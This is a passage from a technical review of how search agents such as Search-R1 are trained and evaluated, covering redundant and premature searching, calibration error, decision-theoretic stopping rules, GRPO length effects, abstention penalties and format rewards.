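| Untrained | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Untrained, with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |

Shao and colleagues also state, in an appendix on the timing of answers, that trained agents answered before reaching sufficient evidence in 76.5% of traces. But their tables put the rate for trained agents at 35.3% overall and no higher than 46.1% for any one agent. The 76.5% may describe a subset of traces, but the paper does not define one. The 35.3% is the better figure to cite because it is clearly defined.

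The last column of the table combines both kinds of mistake. For trace *i*, the calibration error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_i=\sum_{k=0}^{2}P(E=k)\,\big|\,P(\text{answer}\mid E=k)-\pi^*(k)\,\big|$$

where *E* is the number of points the evidence earned on a turn, and π* is 1 for good evidence (*k* = 2) and 0 otherwise. An ideal agent answers as soon as it has good evidence and never before, which gives an error of 0. Suppose a trace has four turns, the last two have good evidence, and the agent answers only on the fourth. Good evidence covers half the turns and the agent answers on half of those, so the error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

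Early answers and redundant searches can both be common because an agent can guess on one question and search for too long on the next. The first column of the table counts traces that never contained a good result, whereas redundant searches happen after the agent has enough evidence. Search-R1 answered on only 8.5% of the turns where it had good evidence, and ASearcher and DeepResearcher on about 20%. Training nearly halved the rate of answers without good evidence, but the average calibration error fell only from 0.329 to 0.309.

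The 8.5% figure overstates redundancy because GPT-4.1-mini compared each result with the query that produced it, not with the original question. In the *Hansel and Gretel* example, a passage naming Humperdinck fully answers the query "composer of Hansel and Gretel opera" and would count as good evidence, but the agent is right to keep searching because it still needs his birthplace. The labels do carry some information, since trained agents were correct 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without it.

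Shao and colleagues illustrate redundant search with the question "Who won the first celebrity big brother on channel 5?" The ReSearch agent's first search returned a passage saying that the comedian Jack Dee won *Celebrity Big Brother 1* in 2001. The agent wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant, searched again, and eventually answered "Jack Dee", which matches the reference answer. But the 2001 series was not on Channel 5, which showed its first celebrity series in 2011, when Paddy Doherty won. The extra searching looks redundant when judged by the reference answer, but it was a reasonable check of a real ambiguity, which the agent then failed to resolve.

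### How queries change in a real search log

Benchmark questions may not resemble the searches agents make in everyday use. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14.44 million requests that outside users' agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. They grouped related queries from the same internet address into 3.97 million sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than ten minutes. Nearly half the sessions contained a single query, and about 90% of the rest had ten or fewer.

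GPT-5 nano labeled how each query in a sample of sessions differed from the one before. About 37% of these follow-up queries moved to another aspect of the topic, 32% repeated the previous query exactly or almost exactly, 22% narrowed it and 9% broadened it. Repetition was most common in fact-seeking sessions, where it made up 34% of follow-up queries overall and 43% by the ninth step. In sessions that required comparison or analysis, it made up 18%.

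Nearly repeating the previous query was unlikely to turn up much new. On average, the results overlapped with the previous query's by 78%, compared with 7% when the agent moved to another aspect of the topic. Agents that needed a new approach could also have broadened their query, but they rarely did, and when they did, they narrowed it again on the next step nearly half the time.

Ning and colleagues also measured whether new words in a query could have come from earlier results. For each query, they calculated

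$$\text{term adoption rate}=\frac{\text{new query words that appear in earlier results}}{\text{all new query words}}$$

Suppose an agent searches for "composer of Hansel and Gretel opera" and then for "Engelbert Humperdinck birthplace". The new words in the second query are "Engelbert", "Humperdinck" and "birthplace". If the first search's results contain the name but not "birthplace", two of the three new words appeared there, and the rate is two thirds. The log does not store results, so Ning and colleagues reconstructed them by sending the queries again.

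The average rate was 54%, or 49% counting only the most recent results. It was 78% for queries that narrowed the previous one and 21% for repetitions. Part of that gap comes from the formula, which assigns 0 to a query with no new words, so every exact repeat lowers the average. Leaving repetitions out raises the overall rate to about 70%.

The rate does not show that agents used what they read. An agent may already have known the name Humperdinck, and a page about a topic will contain many of the words anyone would use to search for that topic. Ning and colleagues give no baseline for how often such matches occur by chance. They describe the measure as a sign that a query can be traced to earlier results, and do not claim that those results caused the query.

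The log also omits the agents' models, prompts and final answers, so we can't tell whether a repeated query came from a stalled search or a deliberate check. Some repetition may even come from the way the log was divided into sessions. The requests came from only 558 addresses, about 26,000 each on average, which suggests heavy automated use. A team training a model with GRPO runs several rollouts of the same question at once, and their similar queries could end up in one session. Ning and colleagues removed unusual bursts of repetition, and fewer than 0.4% of sampled queries resembled questions from four agent benchmarks, but that comparison did not include Natural Questions or HotpotQA, on which Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1.

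### When trained agents go back to old queries

Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *A Picture of Agentic Search* by running the agents themselves. They gave about 205,000 questions to the 3B and 7B versions of Search-R1 and to AutoRefine, a 3B agent that also writes down the useful parts of each result. Each trace starts from one known question, so queries from different attempts cannot mix.

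The agents often returned to a query they had used two or more steps earlier. They tended to alternate between a substantially new query and an old one, which Pezzuti and colleagues interpret as trial and error. They began sending the same query twice in a row around the third search, and they added or removed a few words mainly at the start. They went back to old queries less often on HotpotQA, which resembles their training questions, than on the other two datasets. Better ranking of the search results barely changed these patterns, so they probably come from the agents more than from poor results.

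An exact repeat of an earlier query is easier to judge than most searches because, in a fixed document collection, it returns only passages the agent already has.

The 3B version of Search-R1 had the opposite problem: it rarely searched. On 7,405 HotpotQA questions, it made only 284 searches with the basic search engine, while the 7B version made about 21,700. Most of these questions probably needed a search, since even the untrained 7B model answered only 18% of them from memory. The 3B model's low average also obscures a few very long loops, including one trace that reached 186 steps on a set of open-ended questions.

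Estimates of how often agents repeat themselves depend heavily on the definition:

| Source | What counts as a repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | A copy or near-copy of the previous query, as judged by GPT-5 nano | 32% of query changes |
| Pezzuti and colleagues | An exact copy within the same trace | About 5% on open-ended questions |
| *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* | At least 85% word overlap with the previous query | 0% to 5% of query changes, depending on the model |

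The repeats in Ning and colleagues' log share 82% of their words on average, so many would fall below the 85% threshold in the last row. The models also differ. We therefore can't conclude from the 32% figure that agents repeat themselves six times as often in ordinary use as on benchmarks.

### Failing to find evidence and failing to use it

An agent can answer wrongly because it never found the evidence or because it found the evidence and misused it. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* separates these two failures for six open-weight models, each of which attempted all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the same search engine. A wrong answer counts as a retrieval gap if the model retrieved none of the documents that contain the answer, and as a utilization gap if it retrieved at least one. People had already labeled these documents, so a model judge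 is needed only to mark final answers right or wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Median searches | Share of answer documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 78.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 63.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 64.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 52.0% |

Retrieval gaps caused between 52% and 64% of the errors for five of the models, and 48% for the other, Kimi K2.6. Kimi was almost exactly as accurate as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but more of its errors came after it had found an answer document. Kimi would therefore gain more than DeepSeek from reading and checking its evidence carefully, and less from better queries.

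The model that searched most was the least accurate, but this doesn't show that searching did harm, because models tend to search longer when a question is hard or when they are already failing. Comparing models on the same question removes the effect of difficulty. On the 366 questions where some models found an answer document and others did not, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Finding the evidence thus accounts for far more of the difference in accuracy than the number of searches does, although a model that knows more about a topic may both answer better and write better queries.

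Depending on the model, 78% to 94% of searches added no new evidence document. Traces with wrong answers were about two to three times as long as those with correct ones, and in roughly half or more of the wrong traces the model never found an answer document. Most of the extra searching was therefore a failed attempt to find evidence. Models also kept searching after they had found an answer document, and 58% to 74% of those later searches added no evidence.

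These figures probably overstate the waste, because a search can help by ruling something out. When Kimi K2.6 worked through US states to find the right state bird, its searches about the wrong states returned no evidence for the answer but still narrowed the choice.

To estimate how much better evidence could help, the same study gave GPT-4o all the evidence documents for each question. The model answered 87.5% of the questions correctly. This limit is specific to GPT-4o's ability to use the documents, and stronger models can exceed it, as GPT-5.4 did while doing its own searching.

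### Answering before reading

Some agents see only short snippets when they search and must open a document to read it, so they can fail by never opening one. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, collected 12,000 traces from GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini on three multi-hop question sets, with 1,000 questions from each set per condition. At its lowest reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini answered 215 HotpotQA questions, 261 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 617 MuSiQue questions without opening any document.

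On HotpotQA, 58% of these answers were correct, presumably because a snippet or the model's memory was enough, but on MuSiQue only 23% were correct.

Roh and Han reran the same questions with a rule that rejects any answer until the model has opened a document. Accuracy on the questions where it had skipped reading rose by 15 points on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and by 20 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Across all 1,000 questions in each set, the gains were 3.2 points on HotpotQA, 5.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 9.4 on MuSiQue. Because only the rule changed, with the same model, search engine and questions, this is stronger evidence about cause than any comparison between existing traces.

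The reason for the gain is less clear. When the software inserted the top document's text without making the model open it, accuracy rose by only 3.9 points on MuSiQue, did not change on HotpotQA and fell by 7.4 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Roh and Han tentatively suggest that choosing to open a document matters in itself.

The rule helped only a model that often skipped reading. GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, usually opened documents without it. In tests on three sets of 100 questions, the rule left that model's accuracy unchanged on one set and lowered it on the other two. Some of its attempts reached the ten-step limit before finishing. More reasoning does not always lead to more reading. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget of 1,024 tokens for hidden reasoning made it skip reading more often on all three sets, including by 43 percentage points on MuSiQue.

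Search-R1 can't fail in quite this way, because it has no separate step for opening a document, but it can still ignore the passages it receives.

### Errors behind correct answers

An agent can reach a correct answer through a flawed search. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 research tasks using two agent systems, producing 2,790 traces. They divided each trace into segments that each had a single aim, such as finding a source or comparing candidates. Two language models flagged segments that might contain errors, and human experts checked these and could add others.

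A segment counts as an error only if it introduces or relies on a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affects the answer. Failed searches and abandoned guesses do not count. Even by this standard, 36.9% of the traces that ended in a correct answer contained an error. A reward based only on the final answer would score those traces the same as traces without errors.

Retrieval segments were common but relatively unlikely to contain errors. Errors were much more likely when an agent chose between candidates or wrote its final answer. Missing evidence was the most frequent fault, but traces with rarer faults, such as skipping a check or fixing on one candidate too soon, were more likely to end in failure. This fits the trace in which GLM 5.1 settled on an Indian state and interpreted every later clue to match. More searching would not have corrected that mistake unless the model had also reconsidered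 its choice of state.

### How reliable the labels are

Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models can find such errors. They selected 1,000 traces, averaging 12 segments each, that contained clear, checkable errors. GPT-5.4, reading each trace directly, identified the first error in only 15% of them. They then built an auditing system that lists the agent's claims, checks each one against the evidence and tracks where the agent reused it. Their best result with this system, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 24%, or 12% on the harder traces. Any study that uses a model to locate search errors should therefore have people check the model's labels.

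Models judge narrower questions more reliably. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Roh and Han had Gemini 2.5 Pro recheck whether 450 final answers were correct, and its kappa with the original judge, GPT-5 mini, was 0.92. For SeekBench's labels of individual steps, the kappa between GPT-4.1-mini and human experts was 0.73, not far below the 0.81 among the experts. Ning and colleagues report that two models agreed on 95% of 2,000 query changes, but models can make the same mistakes, so this is only weak evidence that a person would agree.

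A label can also be poorly defined even when agreement on it is high. In SeekBench, a reasoning step is "grounded" only if retrieved text supports every factual claim in it, and a step with no factual claim counts as ungrounded. A sensible plan such as "I need to find his birthplace" is therefore ungrounded. All the agents scored below 0.2 on planning steps, and Shao and colleagues conclude that planning is the agents' greatest weakness, but the low scores come partly from this rule. The rule also affects their finding that training by reinforcement learning does not improve grounded reasoning, because an agent that writes more plans will score lower.

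Human document labels have gaps as well. Databricks found that KARL sometimes took a correct answer from a relevant document missing from BrowseComp-Plus's list, which would make a successful search look like a failure. The opposite error is possible in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, because a document counts as found once it appears in the results, even though the model sees only its first 512 tokens unless it opens the page. According to *KARL*, those tokens cover 86.5% of the benchmark's key evidence, so some utilization gaps may be cases where the model never saw the sentence it needed.

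Even perfect labels would not establish what caused a model's behavior. If a model finds sufficient evidence, searches five more times and then answers correctly, the extra searches are accurately labeled "redundant". But the model might have answered differently without them, for instance because a repeated passage made it more likely to rely on the right source. The trace records only the run that included those searches. To learn what they contributed, a researcher has to repeat the same test over many questions: stop the model when it first has enough evidence, make it answer, and compare that answer with the one it gave after the extra searches.

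## When another search is worth making, and what the reward can teach

To call a search redundant or a stop premature, we need a standard for when a model should search again. Under decision theory, the model should search again only if the expected gain in correctness outweighs the resources the search would use.

### The value of one more search

Let *p*<sub>stop</sub> be the chance that the model is right if it answers now, *p*<sub>search</sub> the chance that it is right if it searches first, and *c* the cost of the search. Searching is worthwhile if

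$$p_{\text{search}}-p_{\text{stop}}>c$$

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and another search would raise the chance of being right from 0.80 to 0.82. If each search carries a penalty of 0.03, this one is not worth making, because it would lower the expected reward from 0.80 to 0.79. If there is no penalty, any search that raises the chance of being right is worth making, however small the gain.

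The cost and the gain must both be expressed as a fraction of what a correct answer is worth. *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) does this for cost by dividing the price of the tokens a model uses by the value of a correct answer. If a million tokens cost one dollar and a correct answer is worth 20 cents, a thousand tokens cost 0.005. On 400 test questions, allowing a DeepSeek model up to three searches added about 5,760 tokens per question, which at that rate cost 0.029 for an average gain of 0.042. The 0.03 in the example is therefore a plausible cost, though more so for a short series of searches than for a single one.

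The gain from a search is the chance that it corrects a wrong answer minus the chance that it spoils a right one. If the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.80 to 0.82, the search could be correcting 3% of answers and spoiling 1%. If no result could change the answer, the gain is zero, even if the model becomes more confident. Search-R1's query about the location of McComb, Mississippi, was close to such a case. In a more general setting, *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that ranking computations by how much information they provide can be arbitrarily far from ranking them by their value to the final decision. For example, a search about Humperdinck's operas might return a page of new facts but leave his birthplace as uncertain as before.

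A model's confidence in its answer is also not enough to decide whether another search is worth making. A search may help more at 80% confidence than at 50%, if a single page would settle the first question and no available document can confirm the answer to the second. But confidence does limit how much a search can gain. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) explains that stopping is certainly right when even perfect information would be worth less than the penalty for getting it. A model that is 98% sure can gain at most 0.02, so it should answer if the penalty for searching is 0.03. A model that is less sure has to estimate the gain for each question, which is difficult. In *SearchHorizonBench*, the predictors that Ning and colleagues fitted to past runs explained less than 2% of the variation in gain between questions.

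Looking only one search ahead can also mislead. A model that cannot name the composer of *Hansel and Gretel* needs two searches to find his birthplace. The first might leave its chance of a right answer at 0.10, and the second might raise it to 0.90. If each search carries a penalty of 0.03, the first looks like a loss on its own, but the two together raise the chance by 0.80 for a total penalty of 0.06. Looking one search ahead is enough if, once another search is not worth its penalty, no later search can become worthwhile (*Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations*, 2026). Multi-hop questions often violate this condition, and for them the model should compare answering now with the best plan that begins with another search.

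### When more text lowers accuracy

A search has a negative gain if it spoils more answers than it corrects. Misleading passages can spoil an answer, and so can irrelevant ones. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from Mistral and Meta with unrelated essays inserted between the evidence and the question. Up to about 30,000 tokens, the models retrieved the evidence almost as well as before, but their accuracy at solving the problems fell much further.

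Jin and colleagues found something similar when they varied the number of passages returned for each of Search-R1's queries. Average exact match was 0.375 with one passage, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. They suspect that the extra passages were often irrelevant, and that training on them taught the model to rely less on search results. They trained and tested each version with its own number of passages, so the comparison does not isolate how extra text affects a single answer.

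If the expected gain is negative, the model should answer even when searching is free.

### How much a stopping mistake costs

Stopping too early and stopping too late are both mistakes, but they are rarely equally harmful. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, prove a theorem for adding up such mistakes. They study software that goes down a ranked list of tools and decides how many to give an agent. The theorem applies to any fixed sequence where the value of stopping at each point is known, so it can also be applied to searches.

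Let *U*<sub>t</sub> be the payoff from stopping after *t* searches, and *F*<sub>t</sub> the best payoff still available from that point on, including the payoff from stopping there. The gap

$$\Delta_t=U_t-F_{t+1}$$

compares stopping now with the best later stop. The model should continue if the gap is negative and stop otherwise, and the size of the gap is the loss from choosing wrongly. Regret is the difference between the best possible payoff and the one the model gets. If the model stops after τ searches out of a maximum of *m*, the theorem states that

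$$F_0-U_\tau=\sum_{t=0}^{\min(\tau,\,m-1)}|\Delta_t|\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{wrong choice at }t]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one.

Suppose a question needs exactly two searches and the model can make at most four. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and each search subtracts 0.05. An answer given before the second search earns 0 before deductions.

| Searches made | Payoff from stopping | Best payoff from continuing | Right choice | Loss from the wrong choice |
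|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | Continue | 0.90 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.90 | Continue | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Stop | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Stop | 0.05 |

A model that makes all four searches makes two wrong choices, each of which lowers its payoff by 0.05. Its regret is 0.10, the difference between the best payoff, 0.90, and its own, 0.80. A model that answers after one search makes only one wrong choice, but its regret is 0.95. Counting wrong choices would make the second model look better, although its regret is more than nine times as large.

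The proof tracks *F*<sub>t</sub>, the best payoff still available, as the model moves along the sequence. *F*<sub>t</sub> stays the same when the model is right to continue and falls by the gap when the model continues past a point where it should have stopped. If the model stops too early, the last gap is *F*<sub>t</sub> minus the payoff it took. These gaps add up to exactly the total regret.

Feng and colleagues use the gaps as weights when they train a classifier to decide where to stop, so that the worst mistakes influence it most. Calculating the gaps requires knowing which tools each task needed, which is possible only for labeled examples. The classifier also decides where to stop before any tool runs. A search agent reads each result before deciding again, so its estimate of the value of continuing keeps changing.

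### Why answer-only training does not favor shorter searches

An answer-only reward sets the search cost *c* to zero. The last two losses in the table would then be zero, and making all four searches would be as good as stopping after two. The search that raises the chance of being right from 0.80 to 0.82 raises the expected score, and a search with no gain leaves it unchanged. When two ways of searching earn the same score, the training objective can separate them only through its one other term, the small penalty for drifting from the reference model. That penalty slightly favors whatever habits the model started with.

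GRPO's arithmetic shows the same indifference. Suppose a model attempts one question five times and scores 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the three correct rollouts used two, three and six searches. The mean score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so the advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.6}{0.49}\approx 0.82\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0-0.6}{0.49}\approx-1.22$$

All three correct rollouts get the same advantage, 0.82, so the shortest isn't favored. If the last four searches in the longest rollout were redundant, training still makes them more likely.

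If redundant queries have no effect on correctness, the advantage neither increases nor reduces redundant searching over many questions. In that case, 60% of these queries occur in rollouts that succeed, where an advantage of 0.82 makes them more likely, and 40% occur in rollouts that fail, where an advantage of −1.22 makes them less likely, so the two effects cancel out.

### Side effects of length and budgets

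The GRPO formula that Jin and colleagues give divides each rollout's contribution by the number of tokens the model wrote, which does create a preference about length. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens for every search, including the query and the reasoning around it. The three correct rollouts then contain 100, 150 and 300 tokens, and the push on each token is 0.0082, 0.0054 and 0.0027, respectively. The push is three times as strong in the two-search rollout as in the six-search rollout.

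The effect is reversed for wrong answers. A failed rollout of 100 tokens gets a push of −0.0122 per token, but one of 300 tokens gets only −0.0041. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) concludes that GRPO favors short responses among correct answers and long ones among wrong answers. On questions that a model usually gets wrong, long failed attempts therefore receive only a light penalty per token.

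The same study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems with and without GRPO's divisions by length and by the standard deviation of the scores. Without them, wrong answers became much shorter. The researchers removed both divisions at once, so the result does not show how much the length division contributed. They also found division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, and Jin and colleagues' PPO formula includes it.

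For a search agent, dividing by length is a poor substitute for penalizing searches. The length excludes retrieved text, so a model that sends many short queries may count as briefer than one that reasons at length before a single query.

A search budget has a more abrupt effect, because it leaves the reward unchanged up to the limit and removes all of it beyond the limit. If software cut off every rollout after four searches, the six-search rollout in the example would end without an answer and score 0. The scores would be 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and that rollout's advantage would change from 0.82 to −0.82. Training would then discourage all of its queries, including any early ones that were useful. The two- and three-search rollouts would still have equal advantages, now 1.22 each, so the model would have no reason to prefer two searches to three.

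### When a model should decline to answer

Sometimes no affordable search will settle a question, and the remaining choice is between guessing and abstaining. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ and abstaining scores 0. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect an answer to score

$$p-\lambda(1-p)$$

This is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, only if

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

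With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes using this relationship in tests of language models. The instructions would state a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

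Exact match has no penalty for wrong answers, so λ and the threshold are both zero. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that when a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Exact match can reward a refusal only if the reference answer is something like "unanswerable". In the GRPO example, if one failed rollout had invented an answer and the other had said it found none, both would get the same advantage of −1.22.

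A penalty for mistakes also makes checking more valuable to a model confident enough to answer, because each increase in its chance of being right is worth 1 + λ times as much as without the penalty. With a penalty of 1, the rise from 0.80 to 0.82 is worth 0.04, now more than the 0.03 deducted for the search. Below the threshold, the penalty can make a search less valuable. A model that is 40% confident should abstain under the same penalty. If a search could raise its confidence to 45% at most, it should still abstain, so the search is worth nothing. Under exact match, the same search could add up to 0.05.

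Rewarding abstention has much the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores *a*, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *a*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

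All these thresholds depend on the model's confidence being accurate, and reinforcement learning can make it less accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterward.

### A proof that a final reward can teach search

A model can learn a good deal about how to search even when the reward does not score individual steps. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a small transformer, the type of network that underlies language models.

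Their agent explores a hidden tree. Each junction has *k* branches, and the goal is at the end of one path. The agent can move down a branch or back up, and at each step it learns only where it is and whether that is a junction, a dead end or the goal. It scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Repeating a move from the same place is illegal and ends the attempt.

Depth-first search is a reliable method for this task. The agent follows a path to its end, then backs up and tries the next untried branch. Yang and colleagues first construct a network that does this with two attention heads, components that look up relevant parts of the agent's history. One head identifies which branches the agent has already tried from its current position. The other detects dead ends and prompts the agent to go back up.

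They then prove that training can produce this network in two stages. In the first, the agent practices on trees one level deep and learns to leave dead ends and avoid branches it has already tried. This is not enough for deeper trees, where the upper limit on its success rate shrinks by a factor of *k* with each added level. In the second stage, it practices on trees two levels deep and learns to leave a junction after trying every branch. It can then find the goal in deeper trees, up to a depth fixed in advance, with a failure rate below any chosen small number.

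The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- The network has a simplified design and starts with all its trainable weights at zero.
- The codes that represent places, moves and labels do not overlap.
- Training moves from one-level to two-level trees, and the second stage updates only one of four weight matrices.
- Each update uses the exact average over all possible attempts, whereas ordinary training estimates it from a sample.
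- The number of branches is large, and the goal is equally likely to lie down any of them.

Simulations with three branches and sampled attempts agreed with the theory, although the second stage took nearly 50,000 updates and also trained a second matrix to speed up learning.

The analysis also confirms that a final reward does not depend on the length of a successful search, so every method that always finds the goal scores 1. A discount makes later rewards worth less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per search, a right answer would be worth 0.81 after two searches and 0.53 after six. Yang and colleagues show that if some branches are more likely than others to contain the goal, a discount factor slightly below 1 favors trying the most likely branches first, which gives the shortest average search. Search-R1's training uses no such discount.

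The agent in the proof learns to avoid repeating itself partly because a repeated move ends the attempt and forfeits the reward. But when Search-R1 sent the same query about Steve Cochran and Ray Teal twice, it lost only one unit of its budget. Unlike web search, the tree also labels the goal, so the agent never has to judge whether it has found the right answer. The proof does not address verification, early stopping or abstention.

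Dead ends are also clearer in the tree, where the agent chooses from a short, fixed list of moves and can tell when it has tried them all. A web agent writes its own queries, and when one fails, the information may be missing or a differently worded query might have found it. A language model also starts reinforcement learning with habits from earlier training, whereas the network in the proof starts with none.

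## Training experiments that reward only the final answer

Rewarding only the final answer does not directly favor short or long searches, but training this way still changes how much models search. Search-R1 searched more as training went on, while KARL, which was trained on much longer questions, came to search far less. The results seem to differ mainly because Search-R1's model searched little before training and KARL's searched a lot.

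### How Search-R1 changed during training

Jin and colleagues tracked the 7B base model during PPO training. Over the first 100 steps, its responses became much shorter and its reward rose slightly. They attribute this to the model dropping filler words and adjusting to the task. After that, response length and reward both rose considerably, and the model searched more and more often.

The later growth in length is weak evidence of longer reasoning, because the measured length includes retrieved passages. One search can add up to 500 tokens, so the responses could have grown even if the model wrote less at each step. The growth in searching also doesn't prove that the model searched more than it needed to, because many of the training questions were multi-hop and the reward rose along with the number of searches.

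Jin and colleagues repeated the training with different starting models and with GRPO. The table gives average exact match over the seven question sets.

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.303 | 0.312 |
| 3B instruct | 0.325 | 0.336 |
| 7B base | 0.431 | 0.350 |
| 7B instruct | 0.385 | 0.396 |

The instruct models started with higher rewards and improved faster, but the base models caught up. Jin and colleagues conclude that the final performance of the two is highly similar, which is true of the training reward but not of the test scores. At 7B, the base model scored 0.046 higher than the instruct model with PPO and 0.046 lower with GRPO.

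Jin and colleagues also describe PPO and GRPO as comparable in the end. GRPO is ahead by about 0.01 in three of the four rows, but PPO is ahead by 0.081 for the 7B base model. GRPO learned faster, since PPO's value model needs time to become useful, but GRPO's reward later collapsed. The researchers saved the model every 100 steps and, when a run collapsed, used the last stable version, so some GRPO scores may come from models with less training. Each combination of model and algorithm has only one score, so it is also unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

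The number of passages retrieved per search affected the course of training as well as the final scores. With five passages, the model learned fastest and had the highest reward within the first 200 steps, but its reward then declined and became unstable. With one or three, it improved more steadily, and three gave the highest reward by step 500, though a shorter experiment would have favored five. The final scores for three and five passages were almost equal on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but on Bamboogle, a multi-hop dataset, the model scored 0.432 with three and 0.352 with five. This fits Jin and colleagues' suspicion that irrelevant passages hurt the five-passage model, since irrelevant text accumulates when a question takes several searches.

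### Changing the reward, the model and the search engine

Many of the same researchers tested other parts of the design two months later. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, first added a format reward, which depends on whether the model uses its tags correctly and finishes with an answer:

| | Correct format | Incorrect format |
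|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

λ was 0.2 for the 3B and 14B models and 0.4 for the 7B models. A rollout can earn the format reward without searching. The reward can still help a model learn to search, because a query without the right tags never reaches the search engine.

The format reward helped the 3B base model most. With PPO, the model's average exact match rose from 0.303 to 0.389, and its score on Bamboogle rose from 0.088 to 0.323. The 7B base model, which had already learned to search well with PPO, gained only 0.003. The average fell in four of the twelve comparisons, although Jin and colleagues say the format reward consistently improves performance. The gains with GRPO are harder to interpret. The scores without the format reward are identical to those published for Search-R1, whose GRPO runs trained the 3B and 7B models at twice the learning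 rate used with the format reward. The lower learning rate might itself have delayed collapse.

The format reward also changes the incentive to stop. Under exact match, a wrong answer and an attempt that never reaches an answer both score 0. With the format reward, the wrong answer scores λ if its tags are correct, while the unfinished attempt still scores 0. A model that has found no useful evidence can therefore gain λ, here 0.2 or 0.4, by guessing in the correct format. If λ is above 0.5, a wrong answer in the correct format outscores a right answer in an incorrect one. Jin and colleagues tried values up to 0.8 and found that large values lowered final performance.

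Jin and colleagues next added a simple process reward, a bonus of 0.1 for rollouts that retrieved a passage containing the reference answer but ended in a wrong answer. It lowered the average in three of four comparisons, by as much as 0.049, and raised it by 0.003 in the other. They suggest that the answer-only reward already teaches good queries, because a model that retrieves the right passage is more likely to answer correctly. The bonus did not reward stopping at the right time, so its failure does not show that rewards for stopping would fail too.

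The starting model made a larger difference. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model specialized for long reasoning, rarely searched early in training, so it had few rollouts from which to learn that searching increases reward. Trained with PPO, it eventually learned to search and averaged 0.344, compared with 0.434 for the general-purpose Qwen model. With GRPO, its training collapsed and it averaged 0.100. At 14B, both kinds of model learned to search, and the gap between them under PPO shrank to 0.027.

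A 3B model did not learn to search when trained on a single question, but 100 questions were enough for it to search stably. With PPO, its average score was 0.295 after training on 100 questions, 0.373 after 1,000 and 0.384 after 10,000, so most of the improvement came within the first 1,000 questions.

The choice of search engine had the clearest effect on how much the model searched. Jin and colleagues trained the 7B base model with four engines, including one that returned random passages. In the table, recall measures how well each engine retrieved relevant passages.

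| Engine used in training | Average recall | Average exact match | How searching changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 | The model soon stopped searching |
| BM25, keyword matching | 0.176 | 0.352 | Searches kept increasing |
| E5, approximate | 0.261 | 0.379 | Moderate number of searches |
| E5, exact | 0.304 | 0.430 | Moderate number of searches |

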